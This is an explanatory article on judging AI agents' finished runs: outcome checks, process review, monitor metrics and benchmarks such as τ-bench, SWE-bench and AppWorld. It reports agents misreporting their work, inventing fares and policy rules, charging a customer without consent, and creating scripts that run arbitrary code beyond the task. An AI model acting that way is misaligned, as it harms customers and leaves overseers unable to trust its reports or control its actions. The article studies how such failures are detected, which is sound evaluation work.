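# Judging an AI agent's work after it has finished

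## What is left to judge when an agent has finished

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with tools that let it take actions such as running code, searching the web, changing a database or sending an email. Someone gives it a task, and it works alone for a few seconds or many hours, then stops. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, found that nearly half of agents' actions were in software engineering, far more than in customer service, sales, finance or other office work.

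When an agent finishes a task, whoever set it must decide whether the agent did it well. A company makes the same decision when it compares two agents, as does a developer who trains a new agent on the record of earlier attempts. Researchers disagree about how to decide, partly because a finished agent leaves several kinds of evidence that may conflict.

### The parts of a run

Most of the vocabulary comes from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide for engineers. In an invented case that illustrates the terms, a customer writes to an online shop that a lamp arrived broken, and the shop tells its customer-service agent to refund the $40 order. The shop's one rule for such cases is that the agent must confirm the customer's identity before it moves any money.

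The agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests where the model names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as the refund tool with an order number and the amount 40. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, carries out the request and returns the result, and the model reads it before choosing its next move. Anthropic counts the harness as part of the agent, so judging an agent means judging the model and harness together, and the same model may do worse inside another company's product.

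A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the moment it stops (a "trial" in the guide). The transcript records, in order, the run's messages, tool calls and their results, and the model's written reasoning where the developer keeps it. Other writers call it a trace or a trajectory. The final report is what the agent tells the user at the end, in this case perhaps "I confirmed your identity and refunded $40." The guide has no separate term for it because it is the last entry in the transcript, but it is often the only entry the user reads.

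The end state is the condition of the files, databases and accounts after the run, regardless of what the agent wrote about them. Anthropic calls this the outcome. In its example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the shop, the end state is an entry in its payment records.

### How a run differs from a chat reply

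Evaluating a chatbot is simple in principle. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the evaluator presents a prompt, collects the response and scores it against a reference answer or a person's judgment. The response is all there is to judge, and it has no effect until someone acts on it. If a chatbot drafts a bad refund letter, a clerk can discard it.

An agent's run has already changed something by the time anyone reviews it. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, and 0.8% of them appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That figure is low, but Claude classified each call without seeing the rest of the run. At that rate, a run of 100 calls would contain nearly one irreversible action on average. Even a reversible mistake stays in place until somebody notices it.

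Length is the next difficulty, although it is easy to exaggerate. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, studied 13.5 million sessions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot from one week of June 2026. The median stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop, which is roughly one run, had 4 tool calls and lasted a minute, short enough for anyone to read. But a session can include many such stretches, and one session in ten had 111 tool calls or more.

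*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, examined a run at the far end of the range, in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning research paper. The main agent made about 554 tool calls and handed work 79 times to sub-agents, helpers that it started itself. Together they generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. That is over nine million words at the usual rough rate of three words to four tokens. The sub-agents produced 89% of the tokens.

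In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report interviews with 12 researchers and research engineers who give agents research tasks, with runs that lasted from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. Nine of the twelve reported spending at least an hour afterwards working out what the agent had done. One discovered by accident that the agent had set a sample size to 20 when it should have been 2,000. A choice like that takes up a single line of the transcript. Suh and colleagues argue that asking the agent for a summary helps only in part, because the reviewer has to know what to ask about. The interviews covered only twelve heavy users, so they don't establish how common this problem is.

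A long transcript can still be incomplete. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agent security, is based on the premise that the reply text doesn't show what the agent did, and that a bare record of a tool call doesn't show the call's effects. Its logs therefore include file changes, network traffic and other side effects. Many records contain far less. The Copilot data that Liu and colleagues analyzed included each tool call's name, timing and success or failure, but omitted all inputs for privacy. With a log like that, a reviewer couldn't tell whether an agent had refunded $40 or $400.

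Some entries carry no information. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes two agent designs that wrote "success" into a status field every time they finished, whether or not they had succeeded. The agent's own record may also be incomplete. When a session grows too long for the model to take in, the harness replaces the older part with a shorter version. This happened in 7.8% of the Copilot sessions and removed over 70% of the text. An agent that writes its final report afterward is working from the shortened record.

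Gaps in the record also create a problem for anyone who wants to measure reviewers. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reviewer who misses a failure gets the same score whether the record contained too little information or the reviewer was too weak.

Finally, a run is hard to repeat. An evaluator with two chatbots can send both the same prompt and ask a person which reply is better. The shop cannot do this with its refund, because after the first run the order has already been refunded and a second agent would face a different task. A fair comparison therefore needs identical copies of the environment. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) sets out the requirements for its comparison platform, which are two fresh virtual computers, byte-identical inputs, a simultaneous start, and minutes of execution before anyone can vote. The paper reports no measured results.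 *BrowserArena* (2025) similarly gave each web agent its own browser and showed voters an animated replay of the steps.

A copy of the computer does not include the internet, however. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which presents a web agent, notes that live websites change from day to day and refreshes its time-sensitive test tasks for that reason. Arena, a platform known for side-by-side votes on chatbots, launched its ranking of agents without such votes. It assigned models at random to real users' sessions and compared signals from single runs, such as whether the user clicked "approve" and how quickly the agent recovered from an error.

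An agent restarted from exactly the same conditions would not repeat the same run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a standard set of 500 software-repair tasks, with ten attempts at each task under each configuration. Runs with identical settings typically diverged within the first 1% of the transcript, even when the setting that controls randomness was set to zero. In one pair, the first 93 tokens of output matched, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

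One of the agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% every time. A second run is therefore good evidence of how reliable an agent is, but not of whether the first run went well.

### Eight ways the refund can go

Three yes-or-no questions sort the possibilities into eight cases. Is the end state right, meaning that the payment records show one $40 refund on this order and no other change? Were the steps allowed, meaning that the agent confirmed the customer's identity first? Is the final report true?

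| Case | End state right? | Steps allowed? | Report true? | What happened | Evidence that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent confirms identity, refunds $40 and reports both | Payment records, transcript and report all agree |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | As in case 1, but the agent adds that it checked the courier's records, which it never opened | Report against transcript |
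| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | The agent skips the identity check, refunds $40 and admits the omission | Transcript against the shop's rule |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | The agent skips the check, refunds $40 and reports that it confirmed identity | Transcript against both the rule and the report |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | The agent confirms identity, the payment system rejects the refund, and the agent reports the failure | Payment records, with a report that matches them |
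| 6 | No | Yes | No | As in case 5, but the agent reports a refund | Payment records against report |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | The agent skips the check, refunds $400 by mistake and reports both errors | Payment records, and transcript against the rule |
| 8 | No | No | No | The agent skips the check, the refund fails, and the agent reports that it did both | Payment records and transcript, each against the report |

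A customer who has only the final report cannot tell cases 1, 4, 6 and 8 apart, because the agent may write "I confirmed your identity and refunded $40" in all four. A reviewer can use the payment records to separate 1 and 4 from 6 and 8, but needs the transcript to tell 1 from 4 or 6 from 8. Someone who looks only at the payment records will pass all of the first four cases, including the two in which the agent might have sent a stranger's money to whoever asked for it. Cases 3 and 4 are corrupt successes, cases 6 and 8 are false successes, and the invented courier check in case 2 is an overclaim.

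The transcript contains the agent's steps, the tool results and the report, but it doesn't quite settle everything, because the payment system's answer to the agent can be wrong. Suppose the system returned "accepted" and dropped the refund an hour later. The transcript would look like case 1, but the payment records would put the run in case 6. The agent would have written a false report in good faith, so the third question is only about whether the report is true, and a false report doesn't show that the agent was dishonest. A wrong end state also doesn't always mean the agent was bad. In case 5, the agent did everything it could have done.

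Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, draw much the same distinctions for customer-service agents. They ask separately whether the agent achieved the goal, whether its actions complied with policy, and whether its claims about its actions match the tool calls it made. Where no written policy exists, they use the agent's instructions instead. Their policy test scores a run 1 if every action satisfies the rules and 0 otherwise. A single forbidden call among 500 fails the whole run, so a long run has many more chances to fail than a short one.

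### Measures for anyone who sorts good runs from bad

Most of the evidence on reviewers, human or automated, is reported as a few statistics. Suppose 10 of the shop's 100 refund runs are bad, and a monitor (an automated system that reads runs and flags some for people to review) flags 12 runs, 8 of which are bad.

Precision is the share of flags that are right, 8 of 12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of bad runs that the monitor catches, 8 of 10, or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of good runs that it flags by mistake, 4 of 90, or about 4%. F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.73 here. These definitions treat a bad run as the thing to detect. A study can instead treat success as the thing to detect, and then a "false positive" is a failed run that the reviewer let through.

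Precision depends heavily on how rare bad runs are. If the same monitor, with the same recall and false positive rate, checks 1,000 runs of which 10 are bad, it still catches 8 but also flags 44 good runs. Its precision drops from 0.67 to 0.15, and people now read more than six flagged runs for every bad one they find.

An F1 score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In one test, Zhao and colleagues asked which permissions an agent did not need. A rule that flagged every permission as unneeded had a recall of 1.0 and an F1 of 0.601, while the best method they tried had an F1 of 0.695.

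Many monitors give each run a suspicion score and leave the cut-off to the user. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often just AUC), measures how well such scores rank runs without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose two bad runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one bad and one good run, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't take into account the share of runs that are bad, so when bad runs are rare, a monitor with an excellent AUROC can still raise many more false alarms than correct ones. Some studies therefore fix a tolerable false positive rate, say 5%, and report the recall at that rate.

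The remaining measure, Cohen's kappa, shows how much two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce. For example, two people review the same 100 runs, and each calls 10 of them bad. They agree on 5 bad runs and 85 good ones, which is 90% agreement. Two reviewers who each picked 10 runs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 for "bad" plus 0.9 × 0.9 for "good"). Kappa subtracts this chance agreement from the actual agreement and divides the result by the largest possible improvement over chance, which gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Reviewers with a high kappa can still be wrong, since they may share a mistake. Pilditch and colleagues likewise point out that agreement between judge models, which are language models that grade runs, does not establish that their labels are valid.

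Which error is worse depends on the purpose. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a test of judge models on long computer tasks, describes the trade-off for developers. Rejecting good runs makes an agent look weaker than it is and throws away useful training examples, while accepting bad runs makes it look better than it is and lets failures into the training data. A shop with its own money at stake may weigh the two errors quite differently.

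### Five views of how to judge

Some people think the end state should decide whether an agent succeeded, because agents find valid routes that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's guide advises engineers to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took", though it also recommends reading transcripts. Others hold that a right result reached by a forbidden route is not a success, so someone must judge the steps as well. A third group wants people to review the work, because people know what they wanted and can notice things the tests don't cover. Those who doubt that enough people can be found would have AI models read every run and flag the suspicious ones. Still others think any judgment after the fact comes too late for actions that nobody can undo, and would have a person or a program step in while the agent is still working.

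These views conflict over the refund. Cases 3 and 4 pass an end-state check but fail a review of the steps. Blocking the refund tool until the agent has confirmed the customer's identity would stop both before any money moved, but it wouldn't prevent the false report in case 6. Hardly anyone relies on one method alone, so people mostly disagree about which should take priority when the results conflict, and which to spend money and reviewers' time on.

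Judging an agent's finished work depends on four questions of fact. Is work that passes its checks correct? Can a reviewer believe the agent's own account of what it did? How many runs must someone review, and which ones? And when developers train agents on reviewers' verdicts, do the agents learn to do the work better, or only to satisfy the reviewer?

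## The case for checking the state the agent leaves behind

An outcome check compares the end state of a run with what the task required. In the broken lamp example, a short program could query the payment records, look for one new $40 refund on the right order and confirm that nothing else had changed. The program doesn't need the transcript or the final report.

People who prefer this method usually start by pointing out that an agent can do a task correctly in many ways. The shop's agent could find the order by its number or by the customer's name, or hit an error and try again, and the refund would be just as good. Anthropic found it too rigid to require certain tool calls in a certain order, as engineers are often tempted to do when they write tests for agents. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing systems) with 507 cases from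 business software. The benchmark allows any order of lookups and any recovery from a failed call, and its main test is whether the final records match the required ones.

A second argument is that an agent's false claims don't change what is in the database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* describes an airline agent that told a customer it had processed a $686 refund when the database had no record of one. Someone reading the conversation might believe the agent, but a database query would show that the refund was missing. A query would also reveal changes made by an agent that told the user it had refused to make them.

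An experiment in *STAGE-Claw* (2026) suggests that some failures go unnoticed without real records. The researchers replaced the actual changes in their tasks with text describing the expected changes, then ran two models on both versions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose from 59.78 to 66.71 on the text version, and Qwen3.5-Plus also scored higher. The researchers attributed the difference to failures that text can hide, such as an invalid write or a missing file. Two models are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

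Outcome checks also take few resources to run, and their results are repeatable. In arguing for them, *ClawsBench* (2026) notes that a program that reads the same database twice gives the same verdict twice, which isn't true of a judge model. Most of the work comes earlier, when somebody has to write down exactly what the correct end state is.

### From a known start to a verdict

The check requires a known starting state, which the harness loads before the agent begins. For the shop, this would be a copy of its database in which the customer has paid $40 for the lamp and nobody has issued a refund. Every run needs a fresh copy. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes from earlier attempts.

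Writing a task's starting and goal states is error-prone. For Apple's benchmark *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft the records that had to exist at the start and those expected at the end. They then gave a strong agent the answers and had it attempt each task, and experts reviewed the results. Of the 300 tasks that reached this stage, the experts corrected about 50 and discarded 42.

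Next, the agent works until it stops, and the harness saves the end state before it deletes the temporary computer or database. It has to save everything that the check will read. *Returning to Development States* (2026) restarted agents from saved progress on a coding task whose check depended on a database. With only the saved code changes, the agents solved the task in none of five attempts. With a complete copy of the machine, including the database, they solved it in four of five. A reviewer who had kept only the code changes would also have been missing the database.

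Evidence can disappear even sooner. WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser, uses a script in the page to detect when an agent fills in a form field that the task didn't mention. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the script's warning. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) filled in an extra field in 36 otherwise correct runs and called the check once after submission, and all 36 passed. In a further test, Abrich stored the warning outside the page, and the check rejected all 12 altered runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

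The program then compares the saved state with the required one. The verdict is usually pass or fail, but some checks give partial credit. Partial credit shows that an agent came close, which is more useful to a developer than to a customer. Ma and colleagues pair each changed record with the expected record it most resembles and score how well the fields match. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 0.865 out of 1 on this measure, but a judge model that also read the transcripts passed only 41.5% of its runs.

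The last step is to look for changes outside the task's scope. *Agent-Diff* (2026) does this by comparing the starting state with the end state to list every record the run added, deleted or altered. Each requirement specifies a kind of change, a table, the values that certain fields must have and the number of matching records. The shop's requirement would be one added record in the refunds table, with the right order number and an amount of 40. The run fails if it makes any change that no requirement covers.

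A program that only checks whether a $40 refund exists would pass a run in which the agent refunded $40 twice, so the number of refunds matters too. In computer science, the postcondition is the requirement that the requested change happened, and the frame condition is the requirement that everything else stayed the same. A check can test the postcondition strictly and still miss violations of the frame condition.

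### Database comparison in τ-bench and τ²-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent that serves customers of an online shop or an airline, with a language model playing the customer. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

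The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per order, so the agent should return the bottle and tell her the two figures, $54.04 and $41.64. The agent scores 1 if the final database is identical to the goal database and both figures appear in its messages. Otherwise it scores 0. The goal database differs from the starting one only by the bottle's return. The agent can look up any number of records, in any order, because lookups don't change the database.

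This design works only if each task has exactly one correct final database. If a customer had no preferred payment method, for example, two good runs could produce different databases. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks with low success rates for ambiguities. They also acknowledge that a run can pass without being acceptable, because the agent might return the bottle without getting the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires.

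Its successor, *τ²-Bench*, adds a telephone company where the customer has to act too. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) build these tasks from small parts, each with three kinds of function. One sets up the problem, for instance by turning on the phone's airplane mode. Another solves it by turning that mode off, and a third, the assertion, tests whether the phone is connected. They combined these parts into 2,285 tasks and selected 114. A program confirmed that the assertions held after the full solution and that leaving out part of it left the task unsolved.

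The telephone tasks use only assertions to decide success. Any sequence of actions that gets the phone working will pass, so this method allows more valid end states than comparison with a single goal database. But an unwanted change that no assertion covers will also pass.

### State-based tests in AppWorld

AppWorld has nine simulated everyday apps, including versions of Gmail, Amazon and the payment service Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), which trains agents on it, the benchmark has 750 tasks, and an agent passes a task only if the final database satisfies several handwritten assertions. These tests can accept several end states and still fail an agent that causes particular kinds of damage.

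In one task, the agent must send Venmo payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three. The tests check which tables changed, confirm that the agent left older requests alone, and match each new request to an expected share by its recipient. Abrich took the correct run and repeated its last request, so one coworker received two. The run still passed, because no test counted the requests and matching by recipient treated the duplicate as the original. Adding one line to count the requests made the tests reject the run.

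Abrich repeated the last write in 48 tasks and found confirmed errors of this kind in six, all built from two templates. The tests were much better at checking the requested work itself, and rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had left out a step or changed a value. Abrich designed the alterations after reading the tests' source code, so these numbers don't measure how often the tests miss real agents' errors.

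An exact comparison of whole databases, as in τ-bench, would catch a duplicate request even if no one had anticipated it. But it would need exceptions for fields that legitimately vary, such as timestamps, and it would fail correct runs on tasks with more than one good end state.

### Hidden tests in SWE-bench

For software, the end state is code. Two correct repairs may look nothing alike, so *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests how the code behaves. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. Each task pairs a real problem report with the project's code from just before a programmer fixed the problem.

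The harness resets the project to that version, and the model produces a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove. The harness applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests, which failed before the original programmer's fix and passed after it, show whether the patch solves the reported problem. The PASS_TO_PASS tests, which passed both before and after the fix, show whether the patch broke something that used to work. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that a patch must pass every test in both groups to count as a successful repair.

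Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 proposed code changes. They kept those that resolved a reported problem, changed the project's test files and made at least one failing test pass. They also dropped tasks whose tests called functions introduced by the original fix, since nobody could have guessed those functions' names.

The median task has 51 tests that check whether existing behavior still works, but only 40% of tasks have two or more tests of the fix itself. Even that many tests can detect damage only to behavior that somebody had already thought to test, and a project's maintainers may still refuse code that passes them all.

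### Counting success over repeated attempts

Because an outcome check is easy to repeat, a developer can run an agent on the same task many times and measure how consistent it is. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k succeed. Researchers average both across tasks. Programmers already used pass@k for code generation, and Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where every customer expects the agent to get it right.

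Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, and its attempts are independent. The chance that three attempts all fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, so pass@3 is 99.2%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, so pass^3 is 51.2%.

| Attempts (k) | Pass@k: at least one succeeds | Pass^k: all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 32.8% |
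| 10 | over 99.99% | 10.7% |

Evaluators have to estimate an agent's true success rate from a limited number of runs. Suppose the agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs at one task. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^3 as the chance that three runs picked at random from those ten all succeeded. There are 120 ways to pick three runs from ten and 56 ways to pick three from the eight successes, which gives 56/120, or 46.7%. Cubing the observed 80% gives 51.2%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average. The estimate of pass@3 is 100%, because any three of these runs include at least one success.

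"Succeeds 80% of the time" can also describe an agent that always solves the same four-fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest. Its pass@k and pass^k are both 80%, however large k is. Real agents fall somewhere in between. In the τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on an average attempt and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks reliably and others rarely or inconsistently.

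The right measure depends on what happens to the failed attempts. A programmer who can test ten patches and keep one that works may care about pass@10. The shop can't issue ten refunds and keep the best one, so pass^k suits it much better. Pass@k is also useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded, which again takes a reliable check.

### Machine-checked mathematics

Formal mathematics is probably the best setting for an outcome check. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a special programming language. Proofs for human readers skip obvious steps, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that Lean requires every step, however trivial. If each step follows from what came before, the proof holds, regardless of how the agent found it or what the agent wrote about it.

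Anthropic used this to produce a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Claude agents worked largely on their own for eleven days. Anthropic reports that people wrote only one line of the Lean code, the statement of the theorem. The result was about 13 million lines long, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, but nobody needs to read all of them to accept the proof.

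Someone does need to check that the theorem in the file is the right one. In this case, a separate program confirmed that it matched the statement in Mathlib, the mathematics library that Lean's users share. The checker could also be flawed, because people have recently found bugs in Lean that an agent could in principle exploit to prove anything. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has been formalizing the theorem by another route, looked for this kind of cheating by asking an agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. It flagged roughly 100 lines out of millions.

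A new result may not have a trusted formal statement, as Fermat's theorem already did. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the limits of efficient calculation. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers using the formula for the more familiar determinant without its minus signs. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the determinant has an efficient recipe of additions and multiplications and the permanent has none. A recipe is efficient if the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the grid's width.

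Both companies supplied Lean versions, with 73,000 lines from Anthropic and 440,000 from OpenAI, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news article. Lean determines whether each proof establishes the theorem written in its file. As 新智元 points out, it can't check that this theorem matches the one in the printed paper, because a premise might be missing or a definition might have changed.

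Suppose the formal definition of a recipe accidentally allowed additions but no multiplications. No such recipe could calculate the permanent of any grid larger than one by one, so Lean would accept a short, valid proof that no efficient recipe exists, even though the proof would be almost worthless.

Two theorems with the same headline can differ in strength, so their exact wording matters. In Anthropic's theorem, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both rates exceed every fixed power of n, so both theorems prove VP ≠ VNP, but Anthropic's bound is stronger.

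There may already be a case where the formal theorem differs from the announced one. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another well-known conjecture about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The news site Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. Citing Anthropic's own paper, it also reports that Anthropic used AI models, and no mechanical check, to compare its formal and printed proofs. Both points concern the much shorter job of matching two statements, which still requires judgment. They don't cast doubt on what Lean verified.

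Proof checking can extend to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. Such a proof is stronger than a set of tests, which try only some inputs, but it covers only the properties that somebody stated.

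### What the method needs

A program can only check a state that it can read. A shop's payment records, for example, would show that an agent issued a refund, but not whether it was rude to the customer. *VeriEvolve* (2026), which builds checks for agents that use tools, found different gaps in different systems. Its snapshots of a PostgreSQL database captured tables and rows but not every kind of object. In Notion, a note-taking and database app, linked views could hide part of the state. Some browser tasks left nothing for a program to observe.

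The specification also has to cover every acceptable result and exclude every unacceptable one. Writing one is manageable for a refund but much harder for a research report, where experts may disagree about what counts as thorough. A specification can also be too narrow. Anthropic found that grading on the CORE-Bench benchmark rejected an answer of 96.12 because the specified answer was 96.124991…. This was one of several faults that made Claude Opus 4.5 look far weaker than it was.

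The person writing a check has to know where side effects might appear. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) acknowledges that its checks confirm the requested state but not that nothing else changed. The researchers therefore reviewed every request to change data in more than 5,800 runs. Unrequested changes were rare, but on 12 tasks the change one agent made most often was to create a script that could run any code on the server with the privileges of the agent's account. The requests showed what the agents had asked the platform to do, but not everything that changed as a result.

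### The booking that failed

Anthropic's guide gives an example of a specification that was too narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy while working on a τ²-bench task about booking a flight. It failed the test as written, but Anthropic's engineers thought its solution was better for the customer.

They use the case to show that capable models can outgrow a fixed test. Their advice to grade results rather than paths is sound where a test demands one sequence of steps, but following it wouldn't necessarily have let this run pass. The original airline tasks compare the final database with a single goal, and an unforeseen booking leaves a different database, so this outcome check would also fail the run until someone read the transcript and revised the goal. Revising the goal is debatable too, since an airline might regard the loophole as a mistake in its policy and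 not want its agents to use it.

The guide also combines checks on results with checks on the agent's actions. In its sample test for a customer-service refund, one check looks for a processed refund and a closed support ticket, and another requires that the agent called the tool that verifies the customer's identity.

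## The case for judging the steps as well as the result

The payment records in Anthropic's sample test don't show whether the agent checked the customer's identity. Suppose one refund request in 100 comes from an impostor. An agent that never checks will still get the other 99 right by luck. Repeating a test that has only honest customers won't reveal the missing check, and the resulting high pass^k would even make the agent look dependable.

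Process review judges the steps as well as the result. The main argument for it is that the end state shows how things turned out once, but whoever deploys the agent also needs to know what the same conduct will do on another day. *PROBE*, a 2026 method for testing whether agents follow policies, describes an assistant that books the flight a user asked for before the user has confirmed the itinerary and price. The booking is correct and the messages are polite, but another user might have refused the price.

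In a real run that Cao and colleagues took from τ-bench's airline tasks, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up her record, which listed her as a regular member, then transferred her to a human colleague and wrote in the handoff note that she was a Gold member. The run got full marks because the agent had retrieved the record and left the database unchanged. A colleague who trusted the note might have paid her money she wasn't owed.

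When the right response is to refuse, an agent can also pass because the conversation ends before it can make the wrong change. Mistral-Large-3 promised another customer that it would cancel a ticket the policy didn't allow her to cancel and add a $100 certificate she wasn't entitled to. The simulated customer agreed and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the changes and the database still matched the goal.

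In software, luck usually means a weak method happened to produce a passing patch. *AgentLens* (2026) found 122 such "lucky passes". In about two-thirds of them, the agent either made repeated, incoherent attempts until one worked or wrote a partial fix that the tests weren't thorough enough to reject. Lucky passes made up 0.5% to 23.2% of successes, depending on the model.

### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

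Cao and colleagues look for corrupt successes with a method called Procedure-Aware Evaluation (March 2026). It divides an agent's actions into reading information, changing records and communicating with the user, then compares them with one another, with the written policy and with the data the tools returned.

The method also measures cost, speed and tone, but only six judgments decide whether a success counts. A judge model, GPT-5, reads the policy, the task's correct answer and the whole transcript, and scores each of the six as 1 or 0. The gated utility is the product of these scores and the benchmark's own verdict:

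Gated utility = task success × policy compliance × policy faithfulness × execution consistency × data faithfulness × intent adherence × question fulfillment

In one airline run, a customer asked Mistral-Large-3 to upgrade his basic-economy booking to economy, put the ticket in his own name and add three bags. The agent didn't look up the new fare. It told him the fare was an estimated $200, which was $69 more than the $131 he had paid. He agreed to pay the $69 from a gift card, and the agent made the upgrade, which cost him $209. It then made the other two changes correctly.

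| Factor | Question | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Does the run pass the benchmark's check? | The final database matched the goal | 1 |
| Policy compliance | Did every action obey the policy? | The agent charged an amount the customer hadn't approved | 0 |
| Policy faithfulness | Did the agent describe the policy correctly? | It correctly said that his three bags were free | 1 |
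| Execution consistency | Do its claims about its actions match those actions? | It reported the changes it had made | 1 |
| Data faithfulness | Did it report the tools' data correctly? | It quoted a fare it hadn't looked up | 0 |
| Intent adherence | Did it respect what the user asked for? | He had agreed to pay $69, not $209 | 0 |
| Question fulfillment | Did it answer every direct question or explain why not? | It left no question unanswered | 1 |

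The product is 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 × 0 × 0 × 1, or 0, so the run no longer counts as a success.

Parts of this verdict are debatable. Cao and colleagues treat the $131 as invented because the booking record showed a payment of $161. But the upgraded flights cost $340, and $340 minus the $209 charge is $131, so the airline's system may have used the same figure. They also write that the customer left believing he had paid $69, although the agent told him in its next message that the upgrade cost $209. The run still scores 0 despite these two points, because he had never agreed to the charge and a single 0 makes the product 0.

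The researchers applied the formula to three models, with four attempts at each task. The last column below is the share of successes that the gate removed.

| Model | Tasks | Original success rate | Gated success rate | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
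| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

This is the source of the paper's main finding that 27% to 78% of successes involved violations. The gate also reversed a ranking. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on the original retail score but lost to it on the gated one. With the gate, GPT-5's chance of succeeding on a retail task four times out of four fell from 58% to 24%.

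The researchers read all 131 of the airline successes that the judge had rejected and agreed with it on about 94% of them. The violations are therefore unlikely to be mostly the judge's mistakes, but they aren't all equally serious. A success counts as "corrupt" even if the agent takes no forbidden action but misstates a rule. Such misstatements made up 26% to 48% of the airline violations, depending on the model. Some could cost a customer money, as when Kimi-K2-Thinking invented a 48-hour window for free cancellation. Others were omissions, such as saying that a basic-economy ticket couldn't be modified without mentioning that the customer could upgrade the cabin.

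Multiplying the six judgments together also makes the test strict. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each one would pass all six only 74% of the time. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their gate treats every violation as equally disqualifying, and suggest weighting violations by risk in future.

### Rules from the agent's own instructions

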